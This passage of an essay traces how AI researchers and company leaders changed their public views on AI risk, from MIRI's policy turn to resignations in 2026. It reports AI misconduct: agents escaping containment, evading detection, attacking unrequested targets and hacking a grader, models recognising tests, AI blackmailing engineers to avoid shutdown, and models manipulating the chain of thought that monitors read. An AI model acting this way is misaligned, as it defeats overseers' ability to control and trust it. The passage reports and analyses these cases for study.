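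MIRI had become less hopeful about technical work. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected, and in a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median forecast for AGI was nine years away. Over the same period it had become more hopeful about policy, because policymakers and the public took the danger more seriously than it had expected. It cited the extinction statement of May 2023 and a Senate forum that the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking the guests for their P(doom). The public warnings therefore helped change MIRI's plans. MIRI still thought its policy work "very unlikely to save us", but more likely to do so than any other plan it knew.

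Some people close to the decision disagreed. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, wanted MIRI to keep a substantial focus on research and to produce evidence that could persuade regulators and laboratories. A reader commenting on the announcement thought MIRI was giving up too early. The reader estimated that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. Physicists had likewise spent decades searching for the ether because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest, which Einstein abandoned. This argument is a good reason to doubt that alignment is impossible, but it is a weaker reply to MIRI's worry about time, because nobody can predict when a breakthrough will come.

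MIRI later stated its forecast more bluntly. In December 2024, it called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments jointly suspended frontier AI research (MIRI, 2024). On another page, MIRI reported that its research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response.

It also went on writing agendas, though now about governance. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, listed about 400 questions for researchers, such as how governments could use controls on specialised chips to enforce a long moratorium. They compared four possible futures:

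- countries build an off switch and eventually halt frontier AI development;
- the US government races to develop advanced AI and control it worldwide;
- private companies carry on with light regulation, much as today;
- countries keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage one another's projects.

They thought every future except the halt carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. They conceded that a halt would be difficult to achieve, would delay AI's benefits and was not a complete strategy. MIRI still held this position in May 2026, when its head, Malo Bourgon, was the guest on Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026).

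### Why agendas are more hopeful than letters

| Agenda | Problem | Worst case named | Prospect of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and Fallenstein, 2014 | Superintelligence whose goals conflict with human interests | "Catastrophic damage" | Useful progress is possible now |
| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | Making AI reliable and beneficial | Losing control of superintelligence | Success is possible |
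| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Accidents from poor design | Harm that people cannot correct | Problems are ready for experiments |
| Critch and Krueger, 2020 | AI's possible part in human extinction | Extinction | No research direction is sure to help |
| Barnett and Scher, 2025 | Superintelligence that nobody can control | Extinction | Poor without a halt |
| Casper and colleagues, 2026 | Safety research that lags behind AI's capabilities | Loss of control; pandemic-scale weapons | Good if funding and incentives improve |

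Most of these authors wanted to attract researchers and funding. Casper and colleagues wrote that Singapore organised the 2026 meeting to "drive investment by private and public actors" in safety research. Soares and Fallenstein ended their agenda with a "call to arms". Funders and young researchers both want reason to believe that progress is possible, so an author who hopes to attract them will leave out the hopeless problems, as Soares and Fallenstein openly did when they selected topics for tractability.

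People who lose faith in technical research tend to stop writing technical agendas. MIRI, for example, has expressed its pessimism in strategy updates, and its 2025 agenda is about politics. Any collection of technical agendas therefore over-represents people who still expect the research to work.

The effect of a document's purpose on its tone is easiest to see where the same people wrote for both kinds of reader. Tegmark's institute organised the October 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence, and Bengio and Russell signed it. Seven months later all three men were on the steering committee for the Singapore meeting. The update that followed expresses hope that people will "embrace AI with confidence" and that companies will have "maximal space for innovation". This tone is more likely to reflect the document's contributors and purpose than a change in the three men's fears. The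 Singapore government and staff of several AI companies contributed, and the document had to attract investment from both governments and companies. A historian who read only agendas would underestimate how worried these scientists were.

The tone is not always hopeful, however. Casper and colleagues wrote that a major AI-assisted biological attack might be possible "within months or years", much sooner than any danger described in the 2015 priorities.

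### Does safety research need the existential frame?

Some researchers think that talk of existential risk harms the field. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) objected to the growing assumption that work on AI safety must involve existential threats. They argued that this framing may exclude researchers who approach safety from other directions, and may lead the public to think that safety is only about catastrophe. They also argued that people who doubt the catastrophic predictions may resist safety measures they would otherwise accept.

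To find out what safety researchers study, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for papers on AI with words such as "safe", "robust" or "align" in the title, abstract or keywords. They found 2,666 papers, added 117 by following references from influential ones, and kept 383 after reading them. The largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs, which can cause classification errors. Others dealt with deliberate attacks on AI systems, poor monitoring, or machines that take dangerous actions while learning. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh saw this research as a continuation of safety engineering in fields like aviation and medicine.

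Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review shows that a great deal of safety research does not need to be framed around existential risk, but it does not reliably measure how common that framing is. A search for "robust" was bound to find many papers on noisy data, and the review left out online forums and most work without peer review, where much of the writing on existential risk appears. The search also ended in November 2023. They acknowledged most of these limits and accepted that existential risk remains an important consideration.

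Critch and Krueger had already answered this criticism in 2020. They agreed that the two kinds of work overlap and welcomed the collaboration this made possible. But they argued that a technique that works on present systems may fail on more powerful ones, and that its early success could create "a false sense of security". On this view, somebody has to ask which techniques will still work, and a researcher who thinks only about present systems has little reason to. MIRI went further in 2024, writing that most of the field worked on topics that had little to do with the core difficulties.

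Safety testing offers a recent example. Casper and colleagues reported that when the evaluation group Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model often remarked that it might be in a test. Apollo concluded that its results were not reliable evidence that the model was aligned. A method that was adequate for weaker models had stopped working as models improved, as Critch and Krueger feared. But Apollo found the flaw by examining an existing system, and people can want tests that a model cannot recognise without believing that AI could cause extinction.

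The disagreement depends largely on how well today's methods will carry over to far more capable AI. If they do, treating AI as an existential risk makes research more urgent but adds few new problems to study. If they do not, 383 papers on present systems could all be sound without addressing the most dangerous problem.

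## Scientists who changed their public position

A later letter may be darker than an earlier one because different people signed it. Following one scientist over several years avoids this problem. If Geoffrey Hinton was calm in one year and alarmed in another, he must have changed his mind, become more open or spoken to a different audience. Dated records of what he said can help distinguish these explanations.

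Individual histories are weaker evidence about the field as a whole. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano left good records because they are famous, and Hinton and Bengio became even more famous by changing their minds. A researcher who has held the same opinion since 2009 rarely makes the news. People also tend to reconstruct their reasons afterwards, so a remark written down at the time is better evidence than a later recollection.

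### Geoffrey Hinton

Hinton helped develop deep learning and joined Google in 2013. In 2015, at a Royal Society conference in London, a reporter from The New Yorker heard him tell Nick Bostrom that he expected AI to reach human level "no sooner than 2070". He also said he was "in the camp that is hopeless", because he thought political systems would use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he was doing the research, Hinton answered that "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

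The reporter then asked whether people could control such an AI. Hinton replied that a baby can control its mother because of biological hardwiring, but that less intelligent things otherwise have a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. He was already pessimistic in the year he signed the hopeful research letter, but he thought the problem was more than half a century away.

Hinton left Google in May 2023. He told The New York Times that he had once thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. The 2015 conversation supports his memory, since 2070 was then 55 years away. His new estimate was 5 to 20 years, though he had little confidence in it. He also feared misuse. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal*, quotes him as finding it hard to see how to stop "the bad actors from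 using it for bad things".

Hinton revised the date for a technical reason. He had long assumed that computer models would improve as they became more like the brain, but by 2023 he suspected that they already had a better way of learning. Thousands of copies of one model can each study different material and then share what they have learned almost at once, whereas people have to pass on knowledge slowly, through language. In a podcast with The New Yorker, he called himself "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks". That is only partly right, because he already doubted in 2015 that people could control a smarter machine, though he did not see the problem as urgent until later.

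By January 2024, Hinton seemed certain that everything would go terribly wrong soon, according to The New Yorker's (2024) description of a lecture he gave to students at the University of Chicago. He joked that he had timed his life perfectly, as he was "going to die before the end".

Geoffrey Hinton became somewhat more hopeful in 2025. At a conference in Las Vegas that August, he argued that any smart AI agent would quickly acquire two subgoals, to stay alive and to get more control, so attempts to dominate it would fail. He proposed that developers instead give AI "maternal instincts", so that it would protect people as a mother protects her baby. He thought most such systems would keep these instincts because they would not want people to die. He did not know how to build these instincts into AI, according to Shibu (2025), in *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Says Artificial Intelligence Needs Programming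 With ‘Maternal Instincts’*.

That December Hinton told Zhao (2025) that he had held this view for only a few months. He had already used the comparison with a mother and baby in 2015, but then he cited it as an exception to show how rarely the less intelligent party stays in control. In 2025 he offered it as a design for safe AI.

Hinton's later statements expressed both more worry and more optimism, for different reasons. At the end of December 2025 he told CNN that he was "probably more worried" than when he left Google, because AI had progressed faster than he expected and had become better at reasoning and at deceiving people, as Ma (2025) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get*. Six months later he described himself as "more optimistic than I was a year or two ago", according to CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI safety*. He had previously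 seen no way to survive superintelligence but now saw two possible ones, AI that cares about people and a design of Bengio's that only makes predictions.

The interview in which he said this also shows that Hinton considers the effect of his words. Kantrowitz (2026), who interviewed him, reported in *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI* that Hinton believes AI systems are already conscious. According to CEOInterviews, Hinton has said he rarely stresses this belief because it "puts people off from the other safety messages". He therefore shares only some of his views publicly, and a change in his public statements could reflect a change in what he chooses to mention.

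Hinton has since become less sure of the maternal idea. In October 2026 he still urged developers to give AI a lasting concern for people, but questioned whether that concern would survive in systems that can rewrite their own code, according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026). In 2025 he had expected most systems to keep it.

His other statements that autumn were dark. In September he warned that AI might "derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", even if nobody used it maliciously (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). In October he joined 400 scientists who wanted a global body to contain AI. That month he also replied to Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who had attacked his predictions (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

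In November Hinton expected a large incident that year or the next, such as a temporary blackout of power or financial systems. He also thought people might have been better off without AI (Booth (2026), *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*). Asked later that month whether AI could exterminate mankind, he said there was "a significant chance of that" but also "a lot of things we could do" to prevent it (Kennedy (2026), *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*). He was still somewhat optimistic about what was possible, but did not think people were trying nearly hard enough.

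### Yoshua Bengio

Bengio was more sceptical than Hinton at first. In 2015 he doubted Bostrom's argument and thought AI research might hit a wall, and in 2017 he worried mainly about people misusing AI. In his October essay, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, Bengio (2026) wrote that in those years he had minimised colleagues' warnings and told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would find a fix in time. He called this motivated reasoning, meaning he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved.

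The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed Yoshua Bengio's mind, because it showed him the field was much further along than he had assumed. He had begun to wonder whether his children would have a future, and recalled feeling "desperate", with no idea how anyone could fix the problem (Goldman, 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix for AI’s biggest*).

Bengio's remarks from 2015 support the timing in this account, but nobody can check the part about motivated reasoning. That part is more believable because it is unflattering to him. It also suits the essay's purpose of persuading employees of AI companies to leave, since those who read it might recognise his earlier excuses.

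In January 2026 Bengio told Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the previous year because of his research at LawZero, a non-profit he launched in June 2025 to build what he calls Scientist AI. Developers train most leading systems to achieve objectives, and Bengio thinks this can teach them to mislead people or resist being shut down. He would instead train a system only to understand the world and give honest, probabilistic answers. It would have no goals of its own and would not try to please anyone, so it should have no reason to deceive. It could also supervise more independent AI systems, for example by estimating how likely their proposed actions are to cause harm.

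Critics doubt the method would work well in practice and fear it will arrive too late because the leading companies are advancing so fast. Bengio conceded that few people who work on catastrophic risk share his optimism. He also thought a technical solution would not be enough, since people could misuse even a safe system to dominate others.

Bengio became more alarmed about current AI within months but kept this confidence. In 2025 he predicted that major risks might appear in five to ten years, possibly sooner, as Fortune reported. By September 2026 he was saying that humanity was already "losing control", and he wanted safeguards like those on nuclear arms, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). His post that month, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, describes AI agents that escaped containment, tried to avoid detection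 and coordinated cyberattacks nobody had asked for.

In the October essay, Bengio nevertheless wrote that he had "never been more confident" of a path to AI that stays under human control. A month later, CBS News quoted his warning in the headline *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* (2026). The two positions are consistent because he is confident that somebody could build safe AI but fears that companies will build a dangerous kind first.

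He also benefits if people believe both of his claims, that existing AI is dangerous and that his alternative will work. Canada and Germany had just committed CAN$300 million to LawZero, which he founded, and he used the essay to recruit for it. This does not make him insincere, but the same confidence would be better evidence if it came from a researcher outside LawZero.

### Eliezer Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky changed his mind the most, and much earlier than the others. In 1996, aged 17, he wrote in his essay *Staring into the Singularity* that he wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. Four years later he co-founded the institute that became MIRI in order to build superintelligence, trusting that greater intelligence would bring greater morality.

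In a series of autobiographical posts in 2008, Yudkowsky explained how he lost that belief. He had come to think, as Bostrom later argued, that a highly intelligent machine might not care about people, so his original project could have killed everyone. The early essay survives as evidence of his enthusiasm at the time, but historians have to rely on his memory for why he changed his mind.

Yudkowsky then spent years treating the danger as grave but possibly solvable. By April 2022 he had largely lost hope, and wrote that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem or even try very hard. He posted this on April Fools' Day, which left some readers unsure how seriously to take it. He made clear that he was serious in a March 2023 article for Time, where he argued that if anyone built superhuman AI under present conditions, the most likely result was that everyone on Earth would die.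 He had refused to sign that month's pause letter because he thought its proposals were too weak. He and Nate Soares made the same case at length in their 2025 book.

He became afraid of superintelligence through abstract argument, years before any system could hold a conversation, whereas Hinton and Bengio changed their positions in response to systems they could use. His first change also predates the 2009 AAAI panel, so it cannot be part of the later shift among AI researchers. He lost hope during that later period, after slow progress in alignment research, including MIRI's.

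### Paul Christiano

Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped invent a method of training AI on people's judgements of its answers. He later headed safety at the US government's AI institute. He had worked on AI risk since at least 2016, and his concern grew more urgent over time.

In April 2023 Paul Christiano published his estimates in a post called *My views on “doom”*. He put the probability of an AI takeover at 22%, including any that happened before AI made human mental work obsolete. He gave a 20% chance that most people would die within ten years of the arrival of AI that powerful, and a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within the same ten years. He warned that his numbers varied from day to day, and that he might say 50% one day and 33% another without having learned anything new.

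On 9 September 2026, Christiano explained why he was joining OpenAI's non-profit board. In a footnote to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years.

Christiano's argument begins with the automation of AI research. OpenAI had predicted that it might be able to do this within 18 months, and Christiano thought it could take from several months to several years. He considered the evidence very uncertain but thought automation might set off an intelligence explosion, despite diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. The field could then make more algorithmic progress in six months than it had in nearly a decade, and the result would be superintelligence.

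The danger comes from companies training AI agents with reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. An agent trained to earn as much reward as possible might learn to seek power, undermine human control and hide what it had done. Researchers had long thought this possible in theory, and Christiano believed recent incidents had made it more than theoretical. He expected that if companies built superintelligence without better alignment, people would permanently lose control of it and "most people could die".

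By November his language was stronger. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) asked him how likely AI was to take over or disempower humanity within a year. Christiano said it was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers proceeded at full speed without precautions. He saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if they did not slow down.

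An OpenAI board member pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month, according to Constantin's *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (2026). He wanted AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect those algorithms from theft, which he thought would take months at least. He admitted that few people shared this view, and stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen. A board member has little to gain by telling his own company to stop its most valuable research, unlike safety specialists, who gain influence when people take their subject seriously.

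### Which probabilities can be compared

| Speaker and date | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, April 2023 | AI takeover | Until AI makes human mental work obsolete | 22% |
| Christiano, April 2023 | Most people die | Within ten years of AI that powerful | 20% |
| Christiano, April 2023 | Humanity irreversibly damages its future | Within ten years of AI that powerful | 46% |
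| Hinton, June 2025 | AI wipes out humans | After superintelligence exists | 10% to 20% |
| Hinton, July 2025 | Catastrophic harm to humanity | 20 years | 20% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | One year | 4% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | Three years | 15% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takes over or disempowers humanity | One year | "More like" 10% than 1% |

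Christiano's two September figures are the easiest to compare, because they cover the same outcome and he gave them on the same day. If the risk stayed at 4% a year, the risk over three years would be about 11.5% (1 − 0.96³). Christiano gave 15%, so he expected the yearly risk to rise. To reach 15%, it would have to average about 5.9% in the second and third years.

A rising risk fits Christiano's argument, since full automation might be a year or more away. But with a slightly different first-year estimate of 5%, a constant annual risk would give 14.3% after three years, almost exactly his three-year figure. He described the numbers as a rough statement of belief, so they are too imprecise to show how fast he expected the danger to grow.

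The November answer can fairly be compared with the 4% from September, because both cover one year and nearly the same outcome. If he meant 10%, his estimate had more than doubled in about two months. But he said only that the risk was closer to 10% than to 1%, and 4% arguably fits that description already, because it is four times as large as 1%, while 10% is only two and a half times as large as 4%. His stronger language and the new evidence he cited suggest that his estimate did rise, but the numbers alone do not establish it.

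The one-in-three chance of superintelligence assumes that developers do not slow down, while the 10% allows for the possibility that they do. Dividing the 10% by the one-in-three chance therefore does not show that he expected a takeover in about 30% of cases where superintelligence arrives.

The 2023 estimates have no calendar dates, so they cannot be compared directly with those from 2026. Comparing the 46% with the 4% could misleadingly suggest that Christiano had become much calmer. The closest match is between the 22% he gave for a takeover in 2023 and the 15% he gave in 2026 for loss of control over three years. If his overall estimate were still 22%, about two-thirds of that risk would now fall before September 2029. His overall estimate may have risen or fallen, but he clearly thinks the danger is nearer.

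Hinton gave two similar figures in the summer of 2025, but they measure different things. Fortune reported the 10% to 20% as the chance that AI wipes out humans once superintelligence exists. The 20% in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) was for catastrophic harm within 20 years. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use "catastrophic" for harm to roughly a tenth of the world's population, from which humanity could recover. If Hinton meant the same thing by the word, his 20% would include disasters that most people survive. Speakers seldom define their terms so carefully, so it is best to compare a person's numbers only when the outcome, period and conditions match.

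### Researchers who stayed unconvinced

Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award in 2019 for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio became alarmed about AI risk after ChatGPT's release, but LeCun did not. The three are a useful group, though a tiny one, because the judges did not choose them for their views on risk or for having changed those views.

LeCun told the BBC in June 2023 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous". He thinks people who expect machines to seize power are projecting human nature onto them, since the wish to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence. He also thinks it is too early to work out how to make human-level AI safe, because nobody has invented it. He compares this to asking engineers in 1930 how to make a jet engine safe, which they could not have explained, though later generations made jet engines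 extremely reliable. Hinton's main reply is that a machine does not need an instinct for power to seek it, because control helps with almost any goal. According to Digital Watch, he also pointed to tests in which AI had tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down.

The two men disagree less about the remedy. When Hinton proposed giving AI maternal instincts in August 2025, LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of what he had argued for years. LeCun wanted developers to build AI that can act only to achieve objectives people give it, within fixed limits such as empathy and submission to humans. Unlike Hinton, he considers this an ordinary engineering problem that people will have time to solve.

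LeCun's confidence depends partly on his low opinion of language models. In October 2024 he told The Wall Street Journal that they were less intelligent than a cat, and that talk of an existential threat was "complete B.S." The hundreds of mathematical results that Christiano cited make that comparison hard to defend, although LeCun's point was mainly about understanding the physical world. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds a different kind of AI, so he now has a commercial reason to think language models are a dead end. In January 2026 Goldman still described him as someone who did not think today's systems posed catastrophic risks.

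Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, has dismissed warnings about AI risk since at least 2015, when he compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. After the extinction statement of May 2023, he wrote that he could not see how AI would wipe people out, and that AI would help people survive other dangers, such as pandemics and climate change. He thinks AI development should go faster.

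Ng also ran an informal test that December. He gave GPT-4 access to a pretend command for starting a nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions, and pointed out that people were the main cause of them. However he phrased the request, GPT-4 never used the command and chose milder options, such as a publicity campaign. The test provides reasonable evidence about GPT-4 but little evidence about the far more capable agents of 2026, some of which broke out of a test environment without anyone trying to get them to.

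Ng also told the Australian Financial Review in October 2023 that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction to bring about regulation that would burden their open-source competitors. Hinton replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. The charge also fits Bengio poorly, since he works outside those companies and tells their staff to resign. It is more plausible against executives, who would have to comply with the regulation and might profit from it.

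## What AI company leaders and staff have said

Warnings from the heads of AI companies are harder to judge than those from academics such as Hinton and Bengio, because alarming statements can bring company heads money or influence. Their employees often hold shares too, but have less say over policy and can lose their jobs for speaking out.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI have both discussed AI's dangers in public for years, so readers can check whether their statements changed with the technology or with their companies' interests.

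### Dario Amodei, 2024 to 2026

Amodei published his most hopeful text, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in October 2024. He had spoken mainly about risks until then, but he thought people underestimated both how good and how bad AI could be. He described how AI might fit decades of medical progress into five to ten years. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he explained that he had wanted to give people "something inspiring to fight for".

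Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still worried in February 2025, when his statement on the Paris AI summit asked for "greater focus and urgency" on several topics, including AI's risks. He expected AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027.

Amodei began *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on the risks of AI, by warning against "doomerism", by which he meant both the belief that catastrophe is inevitable and a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. He thought some of the least sensible voices had dominated in 2023 and 2024, and had called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He wanted rules that imposed the least burden necessary, but wrote that "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today" would change his mind.

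By June he thought some of that evidence existed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he pointed to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how dangerous AI could be to computer security. Until then Anthropic had supported transparency laws, which make companies disclose their safety procedures and test results. Amodei now wanted compulsory testing by qualified outsiders, and he wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, much as American regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

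In September, Amodei asked AI companies to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, and he feared that this progress could outrun people's ability to control the systems. The second was July's break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Some agents sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the agents also tried to hack the "grader" that scored their performance.

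The incident did little damage, but Amodei worried that more skilled agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of such agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast depends on AI getting better at attacking computers faster than people get better at defending them, which is uncertain because defenders can use advanced AI too.

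Amodei still thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compared using them to learn about dangerous AI to studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". By 2026 the models had enough faults to be worth studying, and he thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

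| Text | Danger described | How soon | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Machines of Loving Grace*, October 2024 | Mostly left aside | Powerful AI possibly by 2026 | A hopeful future to work towards |
| *The Adolescence of Technology*, January 2026 | Power that society may be too immature to handle | Powerful AI perhaps in one to two years | Limited, carefully targeted rules |
| *Policy on the AI Exponential*, June 2026 | Cyberattacks on banks and infrastructure, then biological weapons | Cyber risks already present | Compulsory tests and power to block models |
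| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026 | Rogue agents take over the internet | 6 to 12 months | Slower growth in capabilities |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, November 2026 | Misuse and loss of control | "This most treacherous stretch" | Laws that include speed limits |

Over time, Amodei gave nearer dates, made stricter requests, and described more concrete dangers. A botnet that costs hundreds of billions of dollars would be a much smaller disaster than human extinction, but people could foresee it happening within months.

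The sequence is reasonably good evidence that his beliefs changed, because in January he named the kind of evidence that would change his mind, and by September he could point to some. But he himself judged whether it was strong enough, and his company was in a better commercial position by then than in 2023.

Amodei remained more hopeful than many of his critics. In November he rejected the idea that building AI was like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. He thought the right choices could make the risks very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

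### Sam Altman, 2015 to 2026

In February 2015, Sam Altman wrote in a blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He has not given a stronger warning since. In the second part, he asked governments to regulate it. He ran the start-up investor Y Combinator at the time and did not co-found OpenAI until that December, so he had no AI model to promote.

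Eight years later, at a Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal quoted that sentence to Altman, suggested that he might have had jobs in mind, and asked for his view. Altman talked about jobs. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, then told the senators that Altman had still not named his worst fear. Altman replied that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". He did not mention extinction. He proposed a new agency to license the most powerful models.

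Two weeks later he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, which does mention extinction. He probably hadn't become much more worried in that time, so an executive's mild words aren't reliable evidence of mild concern, particularly when the audience can regulate the executive's company.

In 2025 Altman changed both his tone and his policy position. In May he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before companies release powerful AI would be "disastrous" for American leadership, nearly the opposite of what he had proposed two years earlier. In June, in his essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence and that so far it was "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He still listed alignment among the problems to solve, but most of the essay was about abundance.

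Between 2023 and 2025, Altman went from supporting licensing to calling it disastrous. No scientific result explains the change. By 2025, OpenAI had become a much larger business, and the new American administration disliked regulation. He may also have sincerely come to fear losing to China more than he feared an accident.

By September 2026 Altman wanted to slow down. He welcomed federal safety standards but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for a law before acting, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei's requests had become stricter each time. Altman, however, had asked for regulation, warned against it and then welcomed it again, so his public tone is a poor guide to what he believed in any one year.

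### Resignations and the right to warn, 2024

Employees began to criticise their companies openly in the spring of 2024. In May Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent AI, resigned within hours of each other. Sutskever said he was confident OpenAI would build safe AGI, but Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products".

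Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to disparage the company, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused. When the press reported the terms in May, OpenAI said it would not enforce them.

On 4 June, 13 current and former employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind, and six signed anonymously. They listed risks from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control that could end in human extinction. But they asked for protection rather than for slower development. They wanted companies to:

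- stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risks;
- set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, to regulators and to independent experts;
- support open criticism by current and former staff;
- refrain from punishing people who go public after other channels have failed.

The letter helps explain why insiders kept quiet. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. Public statements by company staff before mid-2024 therefore probably understate how worried some of them were, though 13 signatories are too few to show how common the worry was.

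### OpenAI's chief scientist asks for caution

In September 2026 the warnings came from more senior people, who used their own names. On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the essay *An Alien Mind* on the company's website (Pachocki, 2026). He expected that AI could soon drive its own development, and thought nobody was prepared for the consequences. He believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

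His reasons are mostly technical. OpenAI's main way of checking its models is to read their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out in words before it acts. The method depends on never rewarding or penalising that reasoning during training, so that the model has no incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki reported that the method was becoming less reliable for three reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, which developers do have to supervise.
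- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
- Models can do more without writing out any reasoning at all.

A chief scientist has little commercial reason to announce that his company's main safety check is weakening, so this part of the essay deserves weight. He also wrote that OpenAI was steering its research towards AI that improves itself because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. He thought racing towards it might be the wrong choice for researchers collectively, and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common.

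OpenAI released figures the same day that show how hard a slowdown would be. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 days of AI agent work for every day of human work. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day. Altman reposted Pachocki's essay and called it important.

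### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Two days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He added that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives softened their language in the press to sound sensible.

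Coxon accused Anthropic of racing to get there first because it considered itself the only responsible laboratory, according to Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*. He did not accuse it of a specific breach. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but that companies under pressure to race would have to cut corners. He was also troubled that models now routinely recognised when they were being tested.

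The posts had drawn 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation, according to the blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). The public was therefore more alarmed in 2026 than in 2024 partly because the warnings got more attention. The Hugging Face incident and the July statement by company employees had also prepared people to listen.

Coxon's former colleagues supported him within hours. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected his reply and several others. Anna Wang of Anthropic said Coxon's concern was common among her peers. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind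 in June, wrote that his job had been to think about how to stop AI from killing everyone.

Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know how likely literal extinction was, but he saw many ways for AI to go badly and called the pace "frankly terrifying".

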